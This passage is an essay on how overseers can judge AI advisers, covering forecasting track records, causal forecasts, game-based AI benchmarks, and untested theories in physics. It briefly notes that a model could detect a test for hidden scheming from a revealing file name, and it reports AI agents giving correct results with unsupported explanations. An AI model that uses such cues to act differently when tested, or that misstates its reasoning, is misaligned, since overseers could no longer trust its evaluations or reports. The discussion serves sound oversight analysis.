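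Equal average accuracy wouldn't make the two kinds of adviser equally safe, either. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI mistakes may be harder to spot, partly because they don't resemble human ones. They imagine an AI that designs a test for hidden scheming in another model and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. A minister has decades of experience with how human advisers go wrong, such as through flattery or loyalty to an old employer, but much less with how AI systems do.

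When someone has to decide anyway, AI advice should still be compared with the judgment of unaided people. An AI adviser that is right 60% of the time is better than a person who is right 55% of the time, if their mistakes do equal harm. Even then, 60% may be too low for a step the ministry can't reverse.

### When waiting is the greater risk

Limiting action also has drawbacks. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece from American Banker, argues that the 2011 guidance was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, while its replacement recognises the risk of not using models. A bank that waits for validation to finish before using a better fraud detector will miss some fraud in the meantime.

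Refusing untestable advice can do far more harm in an emergency. In the summer of 2020, governments had to choose between mask mandates, stay-at-home orders and limits on gatherings long before good studies of their effects were available. They would still have had to choose if they had refused all untestable advice. Limiting AI to testable outputs would also exclude it from questions about national strategy or which research to fund, where a modest improvement in judgement could be worth more than thousands of correct routine answers.

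For small, reversible decisions, there is little reason to demand more of an AI adviser than of a human one. A city that can cancel a new bus route after three months loses little by trying the system's suggestion, and will learn from the passenger numbers. Strict limits make more sense when acting is hard to reverse and waiting is not. A ministry that delays a 6-billion-euro plant for two years can usually still build it, but it can't recover the money from a plant that nobody needed. The case for strict limits is even stronger when the decision is whether to release a powerful AI system based on an AI-written safety assessment, since there may be no safe way to discover that the assessment was wrong.

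Neither rule is enough when delay also does permanent harm, as it did in the pandemic. Officials then have to compare their human and AI advisers and look for measures that would work under several forecasts. A mask mandate that expires after three weeks requires much less confidence than an order that stays in force until someone proves it useless.

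## Whether a good record carries over to distant, conditional and causal questions

An official choosing between advisers will probably look first at their track records. Those records come almost entirely from questions that resolved within weeks or months, but the official wants to know about a blockade in 2036 or the effect of a subsidy. People who trust track records assume that much of the skill carries over. Sceptics reply that forecasters learn from feedback and have had little of it on such distant questions. The dispute matters more in practice now that the best AI systems roughly match superforecasters on short-range questions.

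### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked students of world politics how likely certain changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last outcomes became known in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the forecasters' scores.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged the chance that each of 21 potential nuclear powers would openly declare and test a weapon. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. People who had worked or written on a topic counted as specialists. The nuclear questions had four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the border questions had nine. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

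| Questions | Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Base rate for every question | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Base rate for every question | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base rate is the share of the listed events that happened. It is a hard baseline to beat because nobody could have known it in advance.

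All the scores get worse as forecasts reach further ahead, partly because more of the events had happened by the later dates. Only 2% of the events in the nuclear questions had happened after five years, compared with 12% after 25, and forecasters can easily score well on events that almost never happen. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had about half the baseline's error. On border questions, both groups beat the baseline by about a third at five years but only slightly at 25.

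*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses a measure that depends less on base rates. It is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. As the forecast horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

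One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can list the conditions. Borders change for all sorts of local reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on both Quebec and Kurdistan. Treisman expects expertise to help most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. If so, an overseer should ask how regular the causes behind a forecast are, as well as how far in the future its date is.

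The evidence is thin, though. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the nuclear list that later declared and tested weapons. Specialists had put their chances over 25 years at 71 to 75%, and generalists at 51 to 54%. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The results count against the claim that long-range skill is impossible, but they don't show that it is common.

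The study does suggest a cheap check on distant forecasts. If the risk in each period stays the same and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event over $T$ periods is

$$1 - (1-f)^T,$$

where $f$ is the chance in one period. A 10% risk over five years then implies 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little by this standard. The nuclear specialists came closest to it, so the people with the best scores were also the most coherent about time. A system that gives 10% for five years and 12% for 25 should at least explain why it expects the danger to fade.

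### Why older forecasts settle so little

There are plenty of old predictions about the year 2000, and scoring them would be much quicker than waiting for new ones to come due. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he could learn little of value from the old predictions.

Some old predictions are precise enough to check. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. Others are too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Even precise predictions can be hard to check because statistics are missing or two sources disagree. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they made a wrong prediction confidently or tentatively. There is usually no simple baseline to compare their predictions with, and few forecasters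 had reason to think that anyone would check.

Studies that score old forecasts can reach very different results because they define success differently. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some of them from a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions, and overall accuracy was quite high. A 2013 study by Fye and others, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with about 38% of shorter ones.

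Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if the event came close to the predicted year. Kott and Perconti accepted any technology that was ready by 2020, however early it arrived. They also rewrote statements that something was "possible" as predictions that it would happen. These choices are defensible, but neither study shows how well an informed reader of the time would have done by guessing.

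### Short-range skill and long-range risk

A more direct test is to ask the same people short-range and long-range questions and see whether those who are accurate on the short-range ones agree about the distant future. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risks by 2100.

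The good forecasters as a group were neither more nor less worried than the bad ones, so their short-range records give an overseer little help in judging estimates for 2100. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, since nobody knows yet which of those estimates are right. But the short-range record may have contained little skill to carry over, because individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

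Among Tetlock's 1997 forecasters, nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and generalists put it at 13%. For the next hundred years, the averages were 40% and 42%. Because the two groups' hundred-year estimates were so close, the specialists' better record gives no reason to raise or lower the long-range estimate.

There is evidence that more capable language models can even be less accurate at long-range forecasting. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the first 12 weeks of measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962 and asked for a range of possible case numbers. The correlation between general capability and accuracy was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead but −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse at the longer range.

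Capable models were better at spotting that case growth was accelerating, so they raised their high-end estimates. The outbreak then peaked, and those estimates were far too high. In simulated epidemics, the correlation was −0.62, but it became +0.61 when Merrill and colleagues replaced the accelerating growth with a straight line and kept the sudden falls. The problem seems to come from accelerating growth that may end abruptly, which is also common in house prices and inflation.

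Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. Suppose two models both give a 30% chance that an outbreak will exceed 100 cases a week, and there turn out to be 80. They get the same Brier score. But the first model had put its 90th percentile (the level it thought cases had a 10% chance of exceeding) at 300, and the second had put it at 3,000. A standard penalty for that estimate is 22 for the first model and 292 for the second. A hospital that bought beds to cover the 90th percentile would buy far more if it relied on the second model.

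The models mostly received unlabelled numbers, and people rarely ask for advice that way. Labelling the numbers as COVID-19 cases in a named country reversed the pattern, but labelling hyperinflation data made no difference. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation but still followed the trend, giving median estimates about seven million times too high.

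### If party A wins

A forecast can also be accurate without answering a policymaker's question. The political scientist Paul Poast made this point in response to Tetlock's study. Knowing that there is a 30% chance that Iran will declare itself a nuclear power is less useful to a government than knowing how much sanctions would raise or lower that chance.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if another event happens. A causal forecast estimates how the outcome would differ if someone changed only that event. In an invented example, party A is in opposition and does best when voters are unhappy about the economy. Its policies lower the risk of a recession by five percentage points whatever state the economy is in.

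| | Weak economy before the election | Strong economy before the election |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this economy | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that A wins | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of a recession if A wins | 45% | 5% |
| Chance of a recession if B wins | 50% | 10% |

A wins half the time, and 64% of its victories come in a weak economy. The chance of a recession given that A wins is therefore 0.64 × 45% + 0.36 × 5%, or about 31%. Only 16% of B's victories come in a weak economy, so the chance of a recession given that B wins is about 16%. A recession is nearly twice as likely after A wins, even though A's policies help prevent one.

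To find the effect of A's victory, the forecaster has to use the same mix of weak and strong economies for both parties. With $e$ for the state of the economy, the two quantities are

$$P(\text{recession} \mid A) = \sum_e P(\text{recession} \mid A, e)\, P(e \mid A),$$

$$P(\text{recession} \mid \mathrm{do}(A)) = \sum_e P(\text{recession} \mid A, e)\, P(e).$$

The "do" means that someone puts A in power regardless of the economy. The second formula gives 21% for A and 26% for B, and the difference is the five-point benefit.

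A track record on conditional questions wouldn't expose someone who confused conditional probabilities with causal effects. A forecaster who answers 31% and 16% is perfectly calibrated and earns the best expected Brier score available from this information. But those answers would badly mislead a voter who took the gap between them as the effect of electing A. Only the answer for the party that wins is scored.

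In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute to suggest how AI could get from conditional forecasts to causal ones. A system can forecast separately for each combination of background conditions, such as a weak economy or a war, changing only the election result within each combination. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but manageable for a machine.

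The calculation gives the right answer only if the list includes everything that affects both the election and the economy. The list must also leave out things that the election changes, such as next year's taxes, because holding those fixed would hide part of the election's effect. The overseer has no outcome to check the list against.

Companies already sell such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition, making both forecasts together to keep them consistent. For users who control the condition themselves, such as a funder deciding on a grant, it recommends a separate tool for causal questions. At least one company tries something like the calculation with many background conditions, according to Alexander, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

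About a year before Alexander's article, the institute found that the AI models of the time did significantly worse on even ordinary conditional questions than on plain forecasts, apparently because they didn't fully grasp what the question meant. Alexander gives no figures. The researchers expect gradual improvement and think current systems are still worse than the best superforecasters. They are preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

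### Replaying a game with one change

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) scores causal forecasts using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which several countries found cities, develop technology, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. The program plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report on each country's cities, treasury and history. A forecaster reads the report and predicts the state of the game up to turn 270. Unlike an election, a saved game can be rerun, so the researchers can also copy it, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and play on. They can then check a forecast for the changed game against what happens in it.

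Lee and colleagues call their causal questions a demonstration. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 475 game worlds and eleven kinds of change, including extra money, altered attitudes between countries and more frequent disasters. At each chosen point, they continued the game from an unchanged copy, a changed copy and a placebo copy with a trivial or irrelevant edit. Eleven language models then predicted how the changes would affect quantities in the game.

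The main score compares predicted effects with real ones:

$$1 - \frac{\sum |\text{predicted effect} - \text{real effect}|}{\sum |\text{real effect}|}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of no effect scores 0. If a change gives a country 10 extra soldiers and a model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is −0.5.

In the standard version of the test, all eleven models scored below zero, so an overseer would have done better to assume that nothing would change. Claude Opus 5 came closest to zero, at −0.08. GLM-5.3, the best at forecasting the unchanged game, scored −0.25. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they often got the size badly wrong. They also changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo edit as after a real one. Telling them about a change seems to have been enough to make them predict a difference.

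Random events in the game limit the best possible score to about 0.39, so chance explains only part of the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 unaided. It reached 0.13 with tools and a manual covering the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. The improvement is encouraging for areas with well-tested models, such as how a disease spreads, but nobody can write an equally reliable manual for a national economy.

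Li and colleagues also had four models advise a weaker AI player. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at forecasting the unchanged game, but its advice gave the worst results, slightly worse than when the player simply reviewed its own plan. Opus 5 and Sol forecast less well but gave better advice. In one game, the player had treated a possible defeat as certain. Opus corrected the mistake and advised it to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. With only four advisers, the ranking could easily change, but the result is a reason not to choose an adviser by forecasting score alone.

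It is unclear whether these results apply outside the game. Alexander argues that even if the real world is harder to forecast, the gap between plain and causal forecasts may be similar in both. Models' overall scores in *CivWorldBench* correlated with their scores on real forecasting tests, though each comparison covered only four to six models. No such comparison exists for causal forecasts, because real events can't be replayed.

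### Knowing the science without seeing what comes next

Skill at answering exam questions may not make an AI system a good adviser on which research to fund. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, asking whether each advance would happen, by what method and when.

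On results from after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time. It correctly predicted whether the advance would happen at all 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late. For example, GPT-5.4 expected a finding about safer opioid painkillers in November 2029, but it came out in December 2025.

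The coin-toss result probably exaggerates the problem. Wu and colleagues made many of their false predictions by altering details of real findings, so the models had to classify very specific claims as true or false. The models did about as badly on results published before their training ended, even though their training data could have included those results. A funder usually asks broader questions, such as whether a field will produce a working treatment within ten years. The result on methods is still a fair warning, because a system can describe a plausible way to make a discovery without being able to predict whether anyone will make it.

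### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters with excellent records elsewhere have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and subject experts had put it at 8.6%.

| Result that AI reached | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
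|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four events aren't independent, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will get all four wrong together. The superforecasters' errors are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four. If the events were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, all four would happen about once in 32,000 tries.

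Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI solved one of these famous mathematical problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, within months. A single surprise proves little, but this one fits a long series of errors in the same direction. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to still doubt that forecasting AI poses any special problem.

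An overseer can't fix this by making every technology forecast more optimistic, because the same tournament participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so an overall score would have hidden the experts' advantage on AI.

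Longer-range forecasts about AI have almost no track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by people, reviews estimates of when AI will match people at most work. In a large survey of researchers, the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey held a year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar milestone, was 2116. Changing a question's wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

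### What can be learned about a strategy

Sarma and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to prepare for several futures. A government would decide in advance which events should change its plans, like the ministry with its chip plant. One such event could be AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help. An overseer can also use these intermediate milestones to judge an adviser.

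Good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find, and Karger and colleagues call them "elusive". A milestone can even favour the wrong adviser. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007 at 18%. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other swaps the two figures.

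Suppose an overseer scores them in 2005 on whether the regime has survived. The first adviser's Brier score is 0.64 and the second's is 0.01, so the overseer keeps the second. That adviser now says a bomb is unlikely, and North Korea tests one the following year. The milestone measured skill at predicting the regime's survival, but by then the overseer needed someone who understood what the regime would do. To avoid this, the overseer could choose milestones for each link in the argument, such as whether North Korea keeps buying parts for enriching uranium.

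A randomized trial is the nearest thing to a replay in real policy. An overseer could ask a system to estimate the effects in many housing trials before anyone publishes the results, then score its estimates. This would test causal forecasting directly, which neither ordinary forecasts nor backtests on past economic data can do. It would mainly cover policies that a government can try on some people and not others, since no one can randomly assign countries to national policies such as building a chip industry.

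Strategic questions are also difficult because opponents react. A real rival can read about a planned chip plant and bring a blockade forward, or build up its own stockpile. The computer players in Freeciv follow fixed rules, and Li and colleagues had to rewrite parts of them because several personality traits had little or no effect on the players' behavior. A model that learns to predict these players very well may have learned only their program. Games between adaptive AI players, or between people, would be a better test, though each replay could then differ for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

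We also see only one course of history, which can be weak evidence about the size of a risk. Suppose one adviser in 1997 thought that the risk of nuclear war was 5% a year, and another thought it was practically zero. The chance of getting through the next 25 years without a nuclear war was $0.95^{25}$, or about 28%, if the first adviser was right, and almost 100% if the second was. Those 25 years without a nuclear war therefore multiply the odds in favour of the second adviser by only about 3.6. Someone who began by thinking the first adviser ten times as likely to be right should still think the first more likely to be right.

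## Whether a scientific theory can earn confidence without a test

Forecasters learned a little about the risk of nuclear war from twenty-five years without one. Physicists who ask whether space comes in discrete units about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres across can't learn even that much by waiting, because no foreseeable instrument can measure anything that small. Many of them trust a theory about that scale anyway. String theory, which describes all particles and forces, including gravity, in terms of tiny vibrating strings, has had committed supporters for decades without any experimental confirmation. If an AI system proposed a theory of quantum gravity, an overseer would have to ask whether anything short of a test can justify believing it, as these physicists have long argued about their own theories.

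### Three arguments for an untested theory

Richard Dawid, a philosopher at Stockholm University who trained as a physicist, thinks a theory can earn confidence without a test. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid 2017) gives three arguments for such confidence. The first is that physicists have looked hard for another theory that solves the same problem and found none. The second is that the theory explains things it wasn't designed to explain. The third is that earlier theories in the field that met similar conditions tended to pass their tests once someone could run them.

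All three are signs that few theories can fit the evidence. If only one can, nobody will find a second, and the one that exists has to solve every problem in its area. The Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, is Dawid's best example. Physicists trusted it for decades before CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012, because no other approach could account for the data. They had no such confidence in any particular version of the mechanism.

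Dawid considers each argument weak by itself. Physicists may have found no rival because they weren't clever enough. But that wouldn't explain why theories without known rivals kept passing their tests, so the field's past record strengthens the argument from the lack of rivals. Elegance is not one of Dawid's arguments. Nobody can measure it, and the claim that elegant theories tend to be right needs evidence from outside the theory.

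Dawid's conclusion is also modest. He asks only whether a theory's predictions would agree with all the data people could collect within some range, such as particle collisions up to a certain energy. He says no scientific theory has ever been conclusively established without empirical tests, and he doesn't expect one to be.

### The no-alternatives argument in numbers

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the first argument into a theorem. Let $T$ mean that the theory's predictions hold, $F$ that scientists have searched and found no rival, and $Y$ the unknown number of rivals. Then

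$$P(T \mid F) = \sum_k P(T \mid Y=k)\,P(Y=k \mid F).$$

The failed search affects belief in the theory only by changing how many rivals we think there are.

Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that a theory has no rivals and an 80% chance that it has nine. Suppose also that the theory is right if it has no rivals. If it has nine, it is one of ten candidates and has a 10% chance of being right. A search for the nine rivals would miss them all 10% of the time if the problem is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard. The physicist thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, so the overall chance of missing all nine is 50%.

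| | No rivals | Nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the search | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the search finds nothing | 100% | 50% |
| Probability after finding nothing | 33% | 67% |
| Chance that the theory is right | 100% | 10% |

The failed search raises the theory's probability from 28% to 40%, but it also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 77%. The physicist has therefore learned more about how hard the problem is for physicists than about the theory. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

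Their proof assumes that extra rivals never make a search more likely to fail or the known theory more likely to be right. It also assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals. The most contested assumption is that the number of rivals might be finite. Anyone can learn something from a failed search unless they are certain that infinitely many rivals exist. To make a finite number plausible, Dawid and colleagues don't count a theory as new if it only changes the value of a parameter or makes exactly the same predictions as an existing one.

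The theorem guarantees that the probability rises, but not by how much. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the rise may be negligible. If the physicist in the example had started with a 1% chance of no rivals instead of 20%, the failed search would have raised the theory's probability only from 10.9% to 11.8%. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting beliefs needed for a larger rise are plausible in a successful research field. His reply works well for particle physics, which already had a series of tested theories when physicists were waiting for the Higgs boson. Quantum gravity has no tested theories, so its supporters have to rely on the record of particle physics and hope that it applies to a much harder problem.

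### The case against

Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, want scientists to say what observation would persuade them to abandon a theory. If none would, they say, the theory isn't scientific. They point to elegant ideas that turned out to be wrong, such as Lord Kelvin's proposal that atoms are vortices. They also question whether physics needs a single theory of all four forces, since gravity may be a different kind of thing from the other three. If it is, a search for rival unified theories would never reveal that physics doesn't need one.

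Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "confirm". In Bayesian statistics, evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability at all. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) jokes that seeing one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus would then confirm that most Londoners are Chinese. Most scientists use the word only for evidence strong enough to rely on. Dawid agrees that arguments made without a test are never that strong, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much confidence such arguments can justify.

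A better objection, from Rovelli, is that a theory lacks alternatives only under certain assumptions. He helped found loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory in which space comes in discrete units. Supporters of each theory call theirs "the only game in town", and each camp is right if you grant its assumptions. An outsider who doesn't know which assumptions to grant can't learn much from either claim.

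Rovelli also applies the Bayesian standard to expected results that didn't appear. Many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find supersymmetric particles, heavier partners of the known ones, but it didn't. If finding them would have raised the probability of string theory, not finding them must lower it. Yet the string theorist Joe Polchinski put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%.

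Dawid and Ellis continued the argument in letters published in Inference as *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017). Dawid pointed out that experiments depend on the same kind of reasoning. In the late 1990s, two teams measured light from distant supernovae and inferred that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Nobody doubted the measurements, but it took years to rule out other explanations, and physicists then had to judge that no unknown explanation remained. If that judgement has value when there are data, Dawid argued, it can't be worthless when there are none. I find this argument convincing but limited, because the supernova teams needed the judgement only for the step from their data to an explanation, while string theorists need it for almost everything.

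In the letters, Dawid and Ellis also found some common ground on the multiverse, the idea that ours is one of many universes. String theory may make testable predictions one day, and a failure would then count against the arguments that had supported it. Nobody can check those arguments in this way for universes that are unobservable in principle. Dawid called this a real problem and left open whether the arguments apply to such universes at all, and Ellis agreed with the analysis. An overseer could likewise distinguish AI-written theories that someone may eventually test from those that nobody can.

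Not every theory meets Dawid's criteria. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid applied them to MOND, a proposal that explains the motion of stars in galaxies by changing the laws of motion instead of adding dark matter. They concluded that neither the no-alternatives argument nor the argument from unexpected explanations supports MOND.

### When an experiment doesn't settle the matter

Even a test may not end an argument. A theory predicts an observation only in combination with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the result doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in the early twentieth century.

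The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases in which a planet strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers kept the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was the cause. This was the right response for Uranus, and they found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, proposing a planet near the Sun called Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was at fault. Vulcan didn't exist, and it took Einstein's general relativity to explain the orbit.

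The sociologist Harry Collins described a further difficulty, which he called the experimenter's regress. Perovic (2017) summarises it in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*: people judge an instrument good because it gives good results, and judge the results good because they come from a good instrument. Collins thought only an agreement reached outside the experiment could break the circle.

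His main example was Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were worse than his, and nobody could tell which detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect.

The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that scientists can break the circle by calibration, sending a pulse of known energy into a bar to see whether the detector registers it. Weber's critics did this, but calibration assumes that a gravitational wave affects the bar much as the pulse does. Nautilus reports that Weber suggested a wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make his detector more sensitive than anyone had calculated.

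Even so, Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 nobody thought Weber had seen gravitational waves, though Weber himself never changed his mind. Weber had damaged his credibility by once reporting signals that matched those of a detector in Rochester. The two laboratories had labelled their recordings in different time zones, so the signals were actually hours apart. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) concludes that experimental evidence alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but that physicists also had good reasons to trust one side more. Far more sensitive instruments detected gravitational waves in 2015.

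### When a machine does the searching

These philosophers and physicists were writing about human scientists, so the inferences about AI here are mine, though their arguments allow for them. Dawid and colleagues list computing resources among the things that determine whether a search succeeds, and Dellsén argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that the chance of a theory having unknown rivals depends on how scientific communities are structured.

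If an AI system can explore thousands of approaches to quantum gravity, its failure to find a rival could be much stronger evidence for a theory than the same failure by human researchers. In the earlier example, suppose the system would miss all nine rivals only 5% of the time. Finding nothing would then raise the theory's probability from 28% to 85%, rather than to 40%.

But the system learned physics from the papers of people who hadn't found the rivals, many of whom wrote that none exist. If there is a 50% chance that this makes the system unable to think of any of the nine, it would miss them all about 53% of the time, and a failed search would raise the theory's probability only to 39%. The search would be no more informative than the human one, however many approaches the system tried.

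An overseer could find out which case is closer to the truth by testing the search. The system could look for rivals to past theories in physics, using only texts written before scientists thought of the actual rivals. If it regularly finds those rivals, its failure to find one to string theory would deserve some weight.

*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that physicists should deliberately develop competing theories, because a theory's unexpected successes count for more when it has real competition. AI search would make this much easier, but someone would still have to check that the competitors are distinct, since a system can produce a thousand versions of one theory by changing a parameter.

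Generating theories in bulk makes elegance even weaker evidence. Suppose one wrong theory in a thousand is elegant and fits all the known data. A physicist who proposes ten theories in a career will rarely produce one like this by accident. A system that generates a million wrong theories will produce about a thousand like this, and a paper that presents only the best one will look as impressive as the physicist's paper.

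Even without AI, physicists can produce many respectable explanations for something that turns out not to exist. Hossenfelder (2017) described an "overproduction crisis" in theoretical physics. In December 2015, data from the Large Hadron Collider hinted at a new particle, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it before more data showed in 2016 that the signal was a statistical fluke.

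Unexpected explanations are also harder to recognise when a machine proposes the theory. When people develop a theory to solve one problem and later find that it solves another, the second success is a surprise. A language model's training data covers both problems, so the model may have built the theory to fit both. Its developers could rule this out only by excluding the second problem from that data.

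### Checked calculations and claims about nature

AI systems have already produced results in theoretical physics that physicists could check, because the results were calculations within accepted theories. In 2025, Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation about black holes. It failed at first but succeeded after he gave it an easier version as a warm-up. He had already worked out the symmetries himself, so he could check its answer.

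A newer result had no existing answer to compare it with. In February 2026, Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and three colleagues, including Lupsasca, released *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Gluons carry the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists use an amplitude to calculate how likely a collision is to have a given outcome. They had generally assumed that a certain type of gluon amplitude was always zero. The team worked out exceptions by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions were long and messy. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model then proved it.

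The researchers checked the formula against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. They also checked it in the limit where one gluon's energy approaches zero, where the amplitude has to behave in a known way. A wrong formula would be very unlikely to pass both.

These checks show that the formula follows from the accepted theory of gluons. They don't test whether that theory describes nature, which physicists know from decades of collider experiments. The exceptions require momenta that are complex numbers, or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider could produce them directly. If an AI wrote a theory of quantum gravity in which space comes in discrete units, an overseer could check the algebra and confirm that the theory reduces to Einstein's at large distances. But any serious rival would have to pass the same tests, so passing them wouldn't show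 that space is discrete.

### Right answers with the wrong explanation

A system can also get a result right and be wrong about why. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, June 2026) describes 28 attempts by AI coding agents to solve a problem in particle physics. Each agent could run a simulation of particles passing a light detector embedded in ice, and had to work out whether the arrival times of the light could distinguish muons from electrons.

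One good way to tell a muon from an electron is to measure the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first, because a muon produces a sharp initial burst while an electron's light is more spread out. Eulig counted an attempt as a "right answer with a wrong mechanism" if the reported result held up on the agent's own data but the explanation contradicted those data or claimed more than they could support.

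| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The research question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The good measure and its explanation | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background information | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

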